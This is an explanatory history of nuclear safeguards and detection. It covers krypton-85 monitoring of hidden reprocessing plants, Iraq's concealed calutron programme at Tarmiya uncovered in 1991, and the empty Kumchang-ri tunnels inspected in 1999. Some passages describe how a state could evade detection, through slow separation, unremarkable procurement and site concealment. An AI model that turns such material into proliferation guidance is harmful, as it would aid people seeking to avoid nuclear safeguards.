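To find a particular plant, searchers have to detect its plume before it disperses into the background. Researchers tested this kind of detection at the reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, West Germany, using weekly air samples taken at five distances between 1985 and 1988. The fuel there released 28 TBq of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium, about twice as much as fuel for weapon-grade plutonium would. Separating 4 kg of plutonium a week at Karlsruhe therefore gave about the same signal as separating 8 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a week.

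| Distance from the plant | Share of weekly samples that detected 4 kg a week | Lowest detectable rate for weapon-grade plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 km | 80–90% | 2 g a week |
| 5 km | 70% | 40 g a week |
| 39 km | 40% | 200 g a week |
| 130 km | 15% | 1,000 g a week |

The last column gives the best cases, in favourable weather. Schoeppner calls these rates reliably detectable, which is too generous. At 130 kilometres, even the krypton-85 equivalent to separating 8 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a week was detected in only 15 percent of samples. If each week's chance of detection is independent, a station at that distance would take almost seven weeks on average to detect such a plant. By then, the plant would have separated nearly seven significant quantities.

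The false alarm rate was below 3.5 percent at distances up to 40 kilometres. At 3.5 percent, a network of 100 stations taking weekly samples would produce about 180 false alarms a year.

In *A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing*, Kemp and Schlosser (2008) chose a stricter threshold. They analysed measurements from Tsukuba in Japan, about 60 kilometres from the Tokai reprocessing plant, and counted a detection only when krypton-85 rose at least 0.14 Bq per cubic metre above normal. In theory, this would give a false alarm in 0.05 percent of measurements. The chance of detection was 10 percent if the plant continuously separated the equivalent of 100 grams of weapon-grade plutonium a day, 50 percent at 300 grams and 80 percent at 900 grams. The lowest rate they could detect was 45 grams a day, with a chance of about 0.6 percent.

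A plant separating 8 kg of plutonium a week separates about 1,140 grams a day, so the sampler at Tsukuba should have detected it more than 80 percent of the time. The detection rate at Karlsruhe was only 40 percent, even though the sampler was closer. Kemp and Schlosser found that detection depends largely on the weather, so it is risky to apply either site's figures to an unknown plant elsewhere.

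### How far a plume stays detectable

Suppose a hidden plant separates 8 kg of weapon-grade plutonium in a week. At 14 TBq per kilogram, it releases 112 TBq over 604,800 seconds:

112,000,000,000,000 Bq ÷ 604,800 seconds ≈ 185 million Bq per second

The plume falls below Kemp and Schlosser's threshold once this has mixed with enough air:

185 million Bq per second ÷ 0.14 Bq per cubic metre ≈ 1.3 billion cubic metres per second

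Each second's release can thus spread through 1.3 cubic kilometres of air before it becomes undetectable. If the wind blows at 5 metres a second and the gas mixes evenly up to a height of 1 kilometre, the plume becomes undetectable when it is about 265 kilometres wide. If the wind is twice as fast and the mixed layer twice as deep, it becomes undetectable at a width of about 66 kilometres.

This calculation assumes that someone samples the air only while the plume is overhead. A weekly sample dilutes the plume with air from the rest of the week. If the plume passes over the station on only one day in seven, it has to be seven times as strong to be detected, or about 1 Bq per cubic metre above the background.

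Separating plutonium more slowly shrinks the plume, as the table shows for the same wind and mixing height. Schoeppner calculated the footprints, which are the average areas where a sample would reveal a plant that releases krypton-85 continuously.

| Time taken to separate 8 kg | Release per second | Width of plume at the threshold | Footprint with today's background | Footprint 30 years after all known releases end |
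|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 185 million Bq | 265 km | 120,000 km² | 1,200,000 km² |
| One month | 43 million Bq | 62 km | 23,000 km² | 275,000 km² |
| One year | 3.6 million Bq | 5 km | 850 km² | 18,000 km² |

A slow plant also gives searchers more time before it has separated enough plutonium for a bomb. The extra time would roughly make up for the weaker plume if there were no background krypton-85 in the air, but at today's background level it does not. A state that wants to avoid detection therefore does better to work slowly.

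### Searching a region for an unknown plant

In much of the world, fresh plumes from known plants make the search harder. Schoeppner and colleagues estimated that these plants regularly raise the krypton-85 concentration more than a tenth above the background across 40 percent of the world's land. The French plant at La Hague released about 226,000 TBq in 2010, nearly two-thirds of the total from the ten plants they listed. At that rate, La Hague released as much krypton in less than four and a half hours as a secret plant would in separating 8 kg of weapon-grade plutonium. When they simulated an extra plant in central France, its krypton had no visible effect on their map. They also simulated a plant on the North American Great Plains, which would probably stay hidden because strong, steady winds there thin out the plume.

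Fixed stations for monitoring krypton-85 would be expensive because they would have to stand much closer together than the stations that look for radioactive xenon from nuclear tests. About 40 xenon stations are enough to cover the world, because the xenon decays within days and little of it builds up. Krypton from a small plant becomes undetectable within a few hundred kilometres, and one proposed network for Europe spaces its stations 300 kilometres apart.

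Schoeppner and Glaser (2016), in *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing*, recommended taking air samples at random places instead. They concluded that, against today's krypton-85 background, only plants separating 8 kg of plutonium a week or more could be detected at a feasible cost.

The chance of success depends on how much of the search area the footprint covers:

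chance of detection = 1 − (1 − footprint ÷ search area)^(number of samples)

For a plant that separates 8 kg of plutonium in a month, the krypton-85 footprint covers 0.23 percent of a search area of 10 million square kilometres, roughly the size of China or the United States. A 90 percent chance of sampling inside the footprint requires about 1,000 random samples, or 33 a day for a month. Schoeppner gives a more cautious figure of about 50 a day. An ordinary measuring system can handle two to six samples a day, so 50 a day would require 9 to 25 systems.

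The same effort would have only a 50 percent chance of finding a plant that takes a year to separate 8 kg. Raising that chance to 90 percent would take about 150 samples a day, or nearly 55,000 over the year. A new weapon programme could easily separate plutonium that slowly. North Korea's older production reactor at Yongbyon, for example, makes only about 8 kg of plutonium a year.

Searchers could save effort by skipping land without roads or electricity. They could also choose each day's sampling sites at the last moment, so that the operator could not pause work before a sampler arrived. But the aircraft would have to fly below 1 or 2 kilometres, because the plume is too diluted above that. Cold War pilots could sample from high altitude, since they were measuring a country's total output against a low background. A government hiding a plant today would be unlikely to allow low flights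 over its territory. The IAEA's wider inspection powers include sampling over large areas, but only with the approval of its Board of Governors.

A known plant is much easier to monitor than a hidden one. Schoeppner's *Detecting Clandestine Reprocessing Activities in the Middle East* uses the example of Dimona, which it assumes separates about 18 kg of plutonium a year. A station in southwestern Jordan would detect the plant's krypton-85 on about 10 percent of days. Two or three stations placed close enough to Dimona, in the most common wind directions, could monitor it almost constantly. That would be useful for checking that Israel had stopped reprocessing, but not for measuring how much plutonium it made.

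At Yongbyon, hills and wind patterns keep the krypton close to the plant. Schoeppner calculated that if North Korea separated about 135 grams of plutonium a day, sensors in Pyongyang, 100 kilometres away, would detect the krypton on about 15 percent of the days when the plant released gas. Sensors abroad would probably pick up nothing unless the rate rose to about 1,100 grams a day. The CIA seems to have recognised the value of a sensor inside the country, because in the 1990s it supplied equipment, presumably for measuring krypton, that Russian intelligence installed in the Russian embassy in Pyongyang.

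### The suspected second plant in North Korea

In July 2003 American officials told reporters that krypton might have exposed a hidden plant. North Korea had expelled the IAEA's inspectors the previous December and had about 8,000 used fuel rods. Observers believed the United States had placed krypton detectors in South Korea and nearby waters (Carnegie Endowment, 2003). On 8 July, according to South Korean media, North Korea told the United States that it had finished reprocessing the rods. That weekend Japanese media quoted American sources as saying that krypton had been detected near Yongbyon (The Washington Times, 2003).

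A week later, *North Korea Hides New Nuclear Site, Evidence Suggests* (Sanger and Shanker, 2003) gave a different account in the New York Times. Officials confirmed that sensors on North Korea's borders had detected raised levels of krypton-85. Computer models of the wind appeared to rule out Yongbyon as the source and pointed to a second plant, perhaps inside a mountain. South Korean intelligence also had a report from an agent of unknown reliability about a second plant northeast of Yongbyon. A senior American official called the new evidence "very worrisome, but still not conclusive".

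Other officials were more doubtful. A spokesman for South Korea's president called the reports "low in reliability", according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Reportedly Operating Secret Nuclear Facility* (2003). On 29 July the Congressional Research Service (2003) wrote that there were signs of some reprocessing. But on 2 October Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, said the United States had no evidence that North Korea had reprocessed the rods, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says Fuel Rods Processed for Nuclear Bombs* (2003).

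People suspected a second plant partly because Yongbyon seemed to have run too irregularly to process all the rods, but it could have processed them quickly. North Korean officials later said they had reprocessed the whole load in less than four months, and Zhang (2009), in *Is North Korea's reprocessing facility operating?*, thought the plant could work at a similar pace. Schoeppner's 2018 list of the world's reprocessing plants includes only one in North Korea, at Yongbyon.

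The report of a second plant was probably a false alarm. The rods held enough plutonium for five or six weapons. At 5 to 8 kg per weapon, separating it in four months means 200 to 400 grams a day, well below the 1,100 grams a day that Schoeppner thinks would be needed for detection abroad. Border sensors might have picked up an occasional faint trace of the gas, but that would have been a poor basis for locating its source. If the sensors did detect North Korean krypton, a mistake in the wind analysis is a simpler explanation for the report than a second plant that nobody has publicly identified since.

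Six years later, in April 2009, North Korea announced that it had started reprocessing again, and in June it said it had processed more than a third of its used fuel. Air samples from outside the country showed no krypton, and a satellite picture from May showed no steam or smoke at the plant. Zhang argued that North Korea was probably telling the truth. He estimated that the gas would be hard to detect more than 200 kilometres away, and thought that a satellite could easily miss the small amount of steam.

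No public account credits krypton-85 with exposing a hidden reprocessing plant. Governments keep their own measurements secret, so an unpublished success is possible. The gas has helped estimate the Soviet Union's total plutonium output, but readings from abroad left the activity of the Yongbyon plant in doubt even though its location was known.

### Ending civil reprocessing

Civil plants release most of the background krypton that makes secret releases harder to detect, so Schoeppner argues for closing them under a proposed treaty to ban the production of plutonium for weapons. Thirty years without new releases would reduce the background to about one-seventh of today's level, or 0.2 Bq per cubic metre. If the laboratory's error stayed at 3 percent of the reading, the smallest detectable increase would fall in the same proportion, from 0.14 to about 0.02 Bq per cubic metre.

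In his simulations, if all known plants stopped releasing krypton, searchers would need on average 20 percent fewer samples almost at once, because the fresh plumes would disappear within days. They would need 60 percent fewer after ten years and 90 percent fewer after thirty. Searching the Middle East would take about 10 samples a day instead of 50 to 100.

Schoeppner considers civil reprocessing uneconomic and unnecessary. France and Japan had not accepted that view when he wrote, and most of the benefit to detection from ending reprocessing would come only after decades. Operators could help sooner by trapping their krypton or reporting their releases every day. Schoeppner and colleagues thought daily reports would make it much easier to recognise an unknown source, but he later estimated that they would reduce the number of samples by only about a tenth in regions with a high background.

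Britain closed its two reprocessing plants at Sellafield in 2018 and 2022, which gives analysts a chance to test how well they can separate one krypton-85 source from another. In *Assessment of emissions from noble gas background sources*, Ross and Brander (2025) described a project to trace air back towards possible sources, using more than 10,000 weekly samples taken at about ten stations from 2005 to 2024. In *20 years of Krypton-85 measurements revisited*, Brander, Ross and colleagues (September 2025) presented results for five of the stations. For each sample, they ran a weather model backwards over 20 days, then used detailed release data from La Hague to estimate how much of the krypton came from there.

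Europe's background level of krypton-85 fell slightly from 2005 to 2011, rose until 2017 and has fallen since, in step with releases from La Hague and Sellafield. The study that found this left open whether its method could also detect a new, undeclared plant.

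## Iraq in 1991: a large enrichment programme missed until after the war

In the 1980s Iraq put most of its nuclear effort into enriching uranium, which releases no krypton-85. Davis and Kay, who inspected Iraqi sites in 1991, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost 5 to 10 billion dollars over ten years. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors visited its main research centre, Tuwaitha, twice a year. Yet other governments learned of the largest part of the programme only after the Gulf War of early 1991.

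### The calutrons at Tarmiya

Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who apparently headed the programme, told inspectors that Iraq turned to secret enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq considered gaseous diffusion but rejected it, partly because the purchases might attract attention. It mainly chose electromagnetic separation, which suited a country with cheap and often unused hydroelectric power. Ernest Lawrence invented the machines, called calutrons, at the University of California in the early 1940s. The United States used them to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and later declassified much of the design information.

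In a calutron, electrons from a hot filament give uranium atoms an electric charge. Electrodes accelerate the charged atoms into a beam, which crosses a vacuum chamber between the poles of a large magnet. The magnet bends the beam into a half circle, whose radius depends on the square root of the atom's mass:

radius for uranium-238 ÷ radius for uranium-235 = √(238 ÷ 235) ≈ 1.0064

Iraq's larger machines had a radius of about one metre, so the two isotopes landed about 13 millimetres apart. Graphite collectors with narrow slits caught them separately.

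A calutron separates uranium isotopes well but very slowly. A beam of 150 milliamperes, Iraq's target, carries about 32 grams of uranium a day, of which only 0.23 grams is uranium-235. *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek* (Albright and Hibbs, 1991) reports that about 90 percent of the uranium fed into a calutron never reaches the collectors. After the machine has run for about 40 days, workers have to take it apart and scrub the uranium off with nitric acid.

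Iraq built its first production plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris about 45 kilometres north of Baghdad. The main hall measured 80 by 120 metres and had room for 70 calutrons. A smaller hall would have raised their product to weapon grade, and other buildings were for the chemical work. Davis and Kay put the plant's design output at 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. That was ambitious, because with four beams in each machine, about the practical limit, and the planned 55 percent operating time, the beams would have carried only about 13 kg of uranium-235 a year. Reaching the upper figure would probably have required partly enriched uranium as the starting material.

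Workers began installing the machines in January 1990, at about one a month. When the war began a year later, eight were running and 17 were in assembly. Iraq declared that Tarmiya had produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 percent, far below weapon grade. Iraq was also building a copy of the Tarmiya plant further north, at Ash Sharqat.

### Why nobody expected calutrons

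American analysts thought calutrons too slow and inefficient for a modern weapon programme and expected Iraq to use centrifuges, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991). A 1982 report from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had warned that calutrons might appeal to a country with plenty of money, spare electricity and labour. It listed 20 countries that had researched the technology, but not Iraq.

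Iraq's purchases reinforced the mistake. Its centrifuge programme needed specialised Western parts, so foreign governments knew about it. The calutrons left a "far fainter trail", a source told the Los Angeles Times (*Iraq May Have Produced Enough Uranium for 2 Bombs*, 1991). No government restricted exports of most calutron parts. Iraq's state electricity company ordered the magnet iron from a European foundry in a rough shape that would not raise suspicion, and Iraqi factories machined it to its final form. In 1989 US Customs seized 27 large vacuum pumps bound for Iraq. Experts suspected the pumps were for enrichment, but apparently did not think of calutrons. The next year Customs let through four high-voltage power supplies without review.

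*The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) describes how an Iraqi engineer visited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in 1979 and asked how its staff had built an unusually large magnet. Gsponer, a physicist who worked there, concluded that Iraq wanted to build calutrons. He mentioned Iraq in a 1980 paper on the technology but could not interest disarmament specialists. Because the visit took place two years before the Osirak bombing, it casts doubt on Jafar's account of why Iraq chose enrichment.

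The conduct of Western intelligence agencies in 1991 suggests that they did not also know, though Gsponer finds this hard to believe. Analysts misread Tarmiya during the war, and afterwards governments briefed the first inspectors to look for centrifuges.

### What the pictures showed

Satellites could photograph the buildings at Tarmiya, which stood above ground. It is unclear how analysts interpreted such pictures before the war, but during it they thought the site might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. According to FAS, an American research group, the US target list of 16 January 1991 contained only two nuclear-related targets, and inspectors later found more than 20 sites connected with the programme.

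Tarmiya lacked some of the usual signs of a secret plant. It had no air defences or rows of fences, although the army kept people out of the whole surrounding district. Its electricity came through an underground cable from a substation several kilometres away, so the last stretch of the supply was not visible, unlike the power lines Charles Reeves had followed to trace the supply of Soviet plants.

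Kay later said that Iraq knew fairly accurately what American satellites could detect. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* attributes this knowledge to the classified satellite intelligence that Washington gave Iraq during the Iran-Iraq War. Kay also said that Iraq made Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat look different, though both were built to the same plans for the same purpose. But his article with Davis describes the buildings at the two sites as identical, so any disguise was probably slight.

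Albright and Hibbs suggest that the plant escaped notice because it had not started large-scale production and so gave off little heat. The transformers beside the main hall could supply about 130 megawatts, or roughly 13,500 watts per square metre of the building, more than a diffusion plant uses. With only eight of the 70 calutrons running, their proportional share would be 15 megawatts, or about 1,600 watts per square metre. That is still more than 20 times the figure for an office building. A good thermal camera might have detected the heat, but it would not have shown what the factory made.

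Analysts eventually recognised that Tarmiya was important from how people there reacted to an air strike. Early in the war an American aircraft, diverted from another mission, hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance pictures then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. Bombers destroyed Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat in large raids soon afterwards, before anyone had established what the plants were for.

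The IAEA had even less information. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high surrounded Tuwaitha, where Iraq developed its calutrons, and Iraqi escorts took inspectors only to the few declared buildings. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* reports that Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the war, discovered "a whole, new area" that safeguards inspectors had never entered. Some governments had pictures of Tuwaitha but could not look inside its buildings. The agency's policy had been not to work with intelligence services, so its inspectors had no pictures to show them which buildings they were missing.

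Analysts could also miss a site when they expected the technology it used. They knew that Iraq was buying centrifuge parts, but nobody discovered before the war that Rashdiya was its main centrifuge development site. Rashdiya therefore escaped the bombing, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* (2003).

### Particles, a defector and old photographs

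The first hint of calutrons may have come from hostages. Iraq had held some Westerners near nuclear sites and released them in December 1990. An official told Albright and Hibbs that particles removed from them, presumably from their clothing, showed signs of calutron activity. As with the fur hat from Tomsk, people had carried dust out of a place that investigators could not enter. But the only source for this is one unnamed official, who said the evidence was not considered conclusive at the time. The evidence does not seem to have influenced the bombing in January or the plans for the first inspection in May.

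The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its nuclear work and admit inspectors. The first team arrived on 14 May 1991 and found that Iraqi workers had stripped the bombed buildings at Tuwaitha and scattered rubble from elsewhere to hide what had been there. At Tarmiya, the inspectors noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical electrical cabinets. Iraq said the site made transformers, but *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that this explanation didn't fit. The inspectors could rule out centrifuges and missiles. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews recorded by the American national laboratory PNNL, Perricos recalls that those who visited Tarmiya came back describing a chemical plant unrelated to nuclear work.

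While the team was in Iraq, a young electrical engineer fled the country. He had trained abroad and returned in May 1990 to fetch his family, but the government forced him to work in the secret programme. He told American officials about the calutrons and knew many of the sites, but he was much less reliable about their output. Newspapers reported his claim that Iraq had 40 kg of highly enriched uranium, which he had only heard from others. In July the inspectors estimated that Iraq could have made 3 kg at most.

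Engineers who had worked on the American calutrons during the Second World War then studied the photographs that inspectors had taken at Tarmiya. Perricos describes one engineer, who recognised the arrangement from Oak Ridge, sorting the pictures into two piles. The engineer said one pile showed the large hall, where Iraq would have enriched uranium to about 5 percent, and the other showed the smaller hall, where it would have enriched the uranium further.

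He identified a calutron plant from snapshots taken by inspectors who had walked through those halls without recognising it. Satellite pictures show far less than a photograph taken indoors, so they could do little to expose the plant while analysts assumed that nobody would build calutrons. The defector had shown that this assumption was wrong before the engineers examined the photographs, so it is hard to say how much they would have recognised without him.

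### The chase to Fallujah

Satellites were better at tracking the equipment. Pictures taken just after the first team left showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha and taking them away. The defector's information gave analysts reason to suspect that the discs were calutron magnets. A complete magnet weighed more than 50 tons, so it was hard to move unseen.

On 23 June a second team, led by Kay, went to a military camp at Abu Ghraib, where American intelligence said the equipment was. Iraqi guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and the camp was empty when they got in. A satellite had recorded cranes loading the discs onto trucks, which took them to another camp near Fallujah. A coded message reached Kay within hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery*.

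Iraq had received at least six hours' notice of earlier visits, but on 28 June the team arrived at the Fallujah camp without warning. The guards again refused entry but let some inspectors climb a water tower, from which they saw a convoy leaving through a rear exit. Albright and Hibbs put it at 60 to 80 trucks, and Davis and Kay at about 100. Other inspectors drove some 30 kilometres around the camp, caught up with the convoy and photographed the equipment, parts of which the Iraqis had not had time to cover. Iraqi security men fired shots and searched the photographers, who kept their film.

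On 7 July, under threat of tighter sanctions, Iraq admitted that it had worked on calutrons, centrifuges and chemical enrichment. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA.

Different evidence was decisive at each step. The particles may have provided the first clue, but people acted on the defector's information. Overhead imagery had already located Tarmiya, and the defector and the Oak Ridge engineers identified what it was for. Inspectors confirmed this by photographing the hidden equipment, which they had found with the help of satellite images. In September, a tip from another defector led inspectors to a room in Baghdad containing records of Iraq's work on a bomb design.

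### How a speck of dust reveals enrichment

Every enrichment plant leaks some uranium, even through good filters. Inspectors wipe dust from surfaces, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in it with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995) distinguishes two methods. Bulk analysis measures all or much of the sample together, while particle analysis picks out single grains under a microscope, some only a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measures each separately.

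The difference matters when ordinary dust hides a few revealing grains. Suppose a sample contains 999 grains of natural uranium, with 0.72 percent uranium-235, and one grain of the same size enriched to 90 percent. Bulk analysis gives the average:

(999 × 0.72 + 1 × 90) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.81 percent

This is only slightly above natural uranium. Measured alone, the grain would be unmistakable evidence that someone had made weapon-grade uranium. But particle analysis costs much more, and few laboratories could do it well in 1995.

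The isotopes can also show how a plant enriches uranium. Commercial plants usually leave about 0.3 percent uranium-235 in their waste, because extracting more is not worth the cost. A calutron leaves much less, since few uranium-235 atoms land in the collector meant for uranium-238. One sample from an Iraqi collector contained only 0.06 percent. No commercial plant produced uranium so depleted, which left electromagnetic or laser separation, and nobody believed Iraq had mastered laser separation before the West. The rare isotope uranium-234 offers another check, because calutrons separate it from uranium-235, while centrifuges and diffusion plants enrich the two together.

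American officials refused to say whether the particles from the hostages contained such depleted uranium. If so, the particles could have revealed the method months before the defector did.

The convoy photographs were probably more important than the samples in forcing Iraq's first admission, on 7 July. The Office of Technology Assessment says that sample analysis played a key part in demolishing Iraq's cover stories and that the evidence was compelling after three inspections, but the third inspection began only on the day of the admission. Only 83 of the 464 environmental and construction samples from the first eight inspections came from the first two. In mid-July, Albright and Hibbs described the inspectors as still looking for the very depleted uranium. The samples helped test what Iraq declared after its admission.

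Such sensitive measurements are also easy to spoil. A scientist from an American laboratory apparently carried nuclear particles from his workplace to several Iraqi sites, where inspectors unknowingly collected them. Building materials could also distort the results, since the concrete in one building contained almost enough natural uranium to be worth mining.

### From Iraq to the Additional Protocol

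IAEA staff believed that routine sampling in the 1980s would easily have exposed the work at Tuwaitha. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that sampling could be a powerful tool, but pointed out that Iraq might have moved the secret work elsewhere if it had known inspectors would take samples. Separate sites would have cost more and might have left more to find through satellite images or informants.

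In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a plan to strengthen inspections and to look for undeclared work as well as check declared material. The agency tested sampling at enrichment plants, reactors and reprocessing plants in several countries, and could sometimes detect their operations from several kilometres away. Its advisers also recommended studying whether it could use commercial satellite images, according to *Possible Applications of Commercial Satellite Imagery for International Safeguards*.

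The agency decided that existing agreements allowed it to take samples wherever its inspectors had access. According to Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue in *The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme*, routine sampling began in 1996 with swipes in enrichment plants and in buildings with hot cells, the shielded rooms where workers handle highly radioactive material. The agency also built a clean laboratory near Vienna, and its head told Reuters (2002) that the laboratory grew out of the first inspections in Iraq.

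Inspectors needed new legal powers to visit other places. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a declared nuclear site at short notice, which would have covered the calutron laboratories at Tuwaitha. They can also ask to visit places elsewhere to resolve a question, but they would first have needed someone to give them a reason to ask about Tarmiya.

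American analysts became more suspicious of Iraq after 1991. According to *Desert Mirage* (2004), this made them reluctant to give Iraq the benefit of the doubt before they made the opposite error in 2002.

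## Kumchang-ri in 1998 and 1999: a suspected reactor site that was an empty tunnel

Four years before that error, analysts at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) made a similar one about North Korea. Satellites had photographed a large excavation at Kumchang-ri (also written Kumchang-ni), in the northwest of the country, and the analysts concluded that it would hold a secret nuclear reactor. American inspectors who went inside in May 1999 found empty tunnels.

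The suspicion was serious because building another graphite-moderated reactor, the type North Korea had used to make plutonium, would have broken the Agreed Framework. Under that 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea had frozen its plutonium production at Yongbyon in exchange for fuel oil and two new power reactors.

### Reading a reactor into a mountain

Satellite pictures showed tunnels and pipelines at the site as early as 1989, according to *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. Analysts became more suspicious when they learned that the military unit that had built the Yongbyon complex was also working there. They thought the dams and pipeline could be part of a reactor's cooling system. FAS's *Kumchangni* cites South Korean reports of a 3,000-volt wire around an artificial lake and a large military force guarding the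 area. It puts the excavation at 400,000 cubic metres, enough for a graphite reactor of about 200 megawatts.

DIA analysts worked out the size of the underground space from the heaps of rock outside, which showed how much rock workers had removed but not the shape of the hole. A cavern 100 metres long, 100 metres wide and 40 metres high has the same volume, 400,000 cubic metres, as 10 kilometres of tunnel 8 metres wide and 5 metres high. A reactor might fit in the cavern but not in the tunnel. The other signs were also ambiguous. A dam can supply water to any factory, and a unit with tunnelling experience would be a natural choice to dig any large tunnel.

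In October 1998 Kim Deog-ryong, an opposition lawmaker in Seoul, said that the electric wiring, the dam and the presence of elite engineers proved that North Korea was building nuclear plants at Kumchang-ri and nearby Taechon. He predicted that the country would soon be able to make enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

### The leak of August 1998

The New York Times made the suspicion public on 17 August 1998. Unnamed officials told the paper that American intelligence agencies believed North Korea intended to build a reactor and a reprocessing centre under the mountain, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998*. The officials cited satellite pictures and other intelligence that they would not describe. Estimates of the time needed to finish the project ranged from two to six years. The next day, the Los Angeles Times reported that analysts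 put the workforce at 15,000 (*15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say*).

According to Lewis's *Applying New Tools to Nonproliferation*, someone leaked the story before the agencies had reached a joint judgement. Accounts conflict on what each agency believed. Joel Wit, the State Department official who later led the inspection, recalls in *What I Learned Leading America's 1st Nuclear Inspection in North Korea* (2019) that the DIA was almost alone in finding the evidence damning, while the CIA considered it circumstantial. But a trade newsletter reported in August 1998 that DIA experts were leaning towards an industrial or military purpose unrelated to the nuclear programme, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August, 1998*. The DIA's analysts may have disagreed with one another or changed their minds. Some officials told the newsletter the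 digging was so easy to spot that North Korea must have wanted the Americans to find it, perhaps to press them to lift sanctions.

The newspapers also got the location wrong. They placed the site 25 miles northeast of Yongbyon, but the coordinates FAS gives are to the northwest.

### Quinones's warning

C. Kenneth Quinones, a former State Department official who had made thirteen trips to North Korea, thought the press was mistaking a construction site for a nuclear plant. In *North Korea's Underground Construction* (1998), he explained that the country's military leaders remembered the American bombing of the Korean War and had put most military installations and many factories underground. While living at Yongbyon in 1995 and 1996, he had heard explosions inside a nearby mountain, watched the piles of rock grow, and concluded that soldiers were building bunkers to protect anti-aircraft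 weapons. At the resort of Myohyang-san, thousands of workers were tunnelling into a mountain to build an exhibition hall for gifts to the country's leader, Kim Jong Il.

Quinones had also flown near the reported site by helicopter in 1997 and seen nothing unusual. Workers at a big tunnelling project at Unsan, about 25 miles northeast of Yongbyon, were mining gold. These observations were not evidence about Kumchang-ri, because he was relying on the location given in newspapers. His general argument did not depend on the location. A tunnel is weak evidence of a nuclear plant in a country with so many tunnels. The *Report to the Speaker, U.S. House of Representatives* (1999), by a group of Republican lawmakers called the North Korea Advisory Group, cited an estimate of 8,000 underground structures.

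Quinones called for a visit to the site, writing that "Spy satellites and their pictures cannot think." Wit replied in Kim, Cleveland and Wit's *Discussion of NAPSNet Forum #21* (1998) that a visit so early would reveal only a big hole in the ground, which would help North Korea deny the reports. He wanted the right to return every year. He was on leave and had not seen the new intelligence, but he doubted that the case rested on satellite pictures alone, because even officials who supported the Agreed Framework were taking it seriously.

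### The price of a visit

The United States had no automatic right to enter the site. North Korea first said it was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let the Americans in. Talks in Pyongyang in November 1998 failed, and the two sides did not agree on access until March 1999. North Korea dropped its demand for cash, and the United States promised a pilot project for growing potatoes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*.

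NTI reports that after the inspection North Korea received 600,000 tons of food worth about $300 million, the sum it had originally demanded. The American government insisted that the food was humanitarian aid. According to the Arms Control Association, 600,000 tons was the total American food aid for the year, and the government announced 400,000 tons of it on 17 May, the day before the inspectors' trip began. The United States had given 500,000 tons in 1998, so North Korea would probably have received much of the food anyway.

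Ten months passed between the leak and the published findings. Lewis argues that this lost time mattered when President Clinton's administration later ran out of time to negotiate a deal on North Korean missiles. Wit also sees a benefit, because a visit by Clinton's envoy a week after the inspection led to high-level meetings between the two governments.

### Inside the tunnels

Days before the inspectors left, DIA analysts showed them a plastic scale model of the mountain. Removing the peak revealed a cavern with a reactor inside.

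The team of 14 measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex from 20 to 22 May 1999. North Korean officials had nearly called off the arrangements because they suspected that a laser for measuring the tunnels was a spying device. On the last day, soldiers caught an American intelligence analyst sketching wooden barracks, which were off limits, and detained the whole team for hours. The inspectors had to leave their notebooks behind but kept their videotapes. The State Department's public report, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), mentions only North Korea's "good cooperation".

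The report, published on 25 June, said that the digging was almost complete but that almost all the tunnels were still bare rock. The inspectors saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment there. FAS lists the technical conclusions:

- The site did not contain a plutonium production reactor or a reprocessing plant, either finished or under construction.
- Its size and layout made it unsuitable for a plutonium production reactor, especially a graphite-moderated one like those at Yongbyon.
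- It was not well designed for reprocessing.
- It could support such a facility in future, but only with substantial modifications.

Sceptics suggested that North Korea had removed key equipment before the visit, because satellite images had shown more vehicles and people at the site. The State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, replied in a *Daily Press Briefing* (1999) that construction was not far enough along for such equipment to be expected. The bare rock supports him, since workers could not easily have removed a reactor's foundations and shielding without leaving a trace. A second American team found the tunnels unchanged and empty in May 2000, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

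Critics also said, correctly, that the inspections could not rule out a later conversion. Rubin argued that repeated visits would discourage North Korea from trying, but the visits depended on the Agreed Framework, which collapsed under the next president, George W. Bush.

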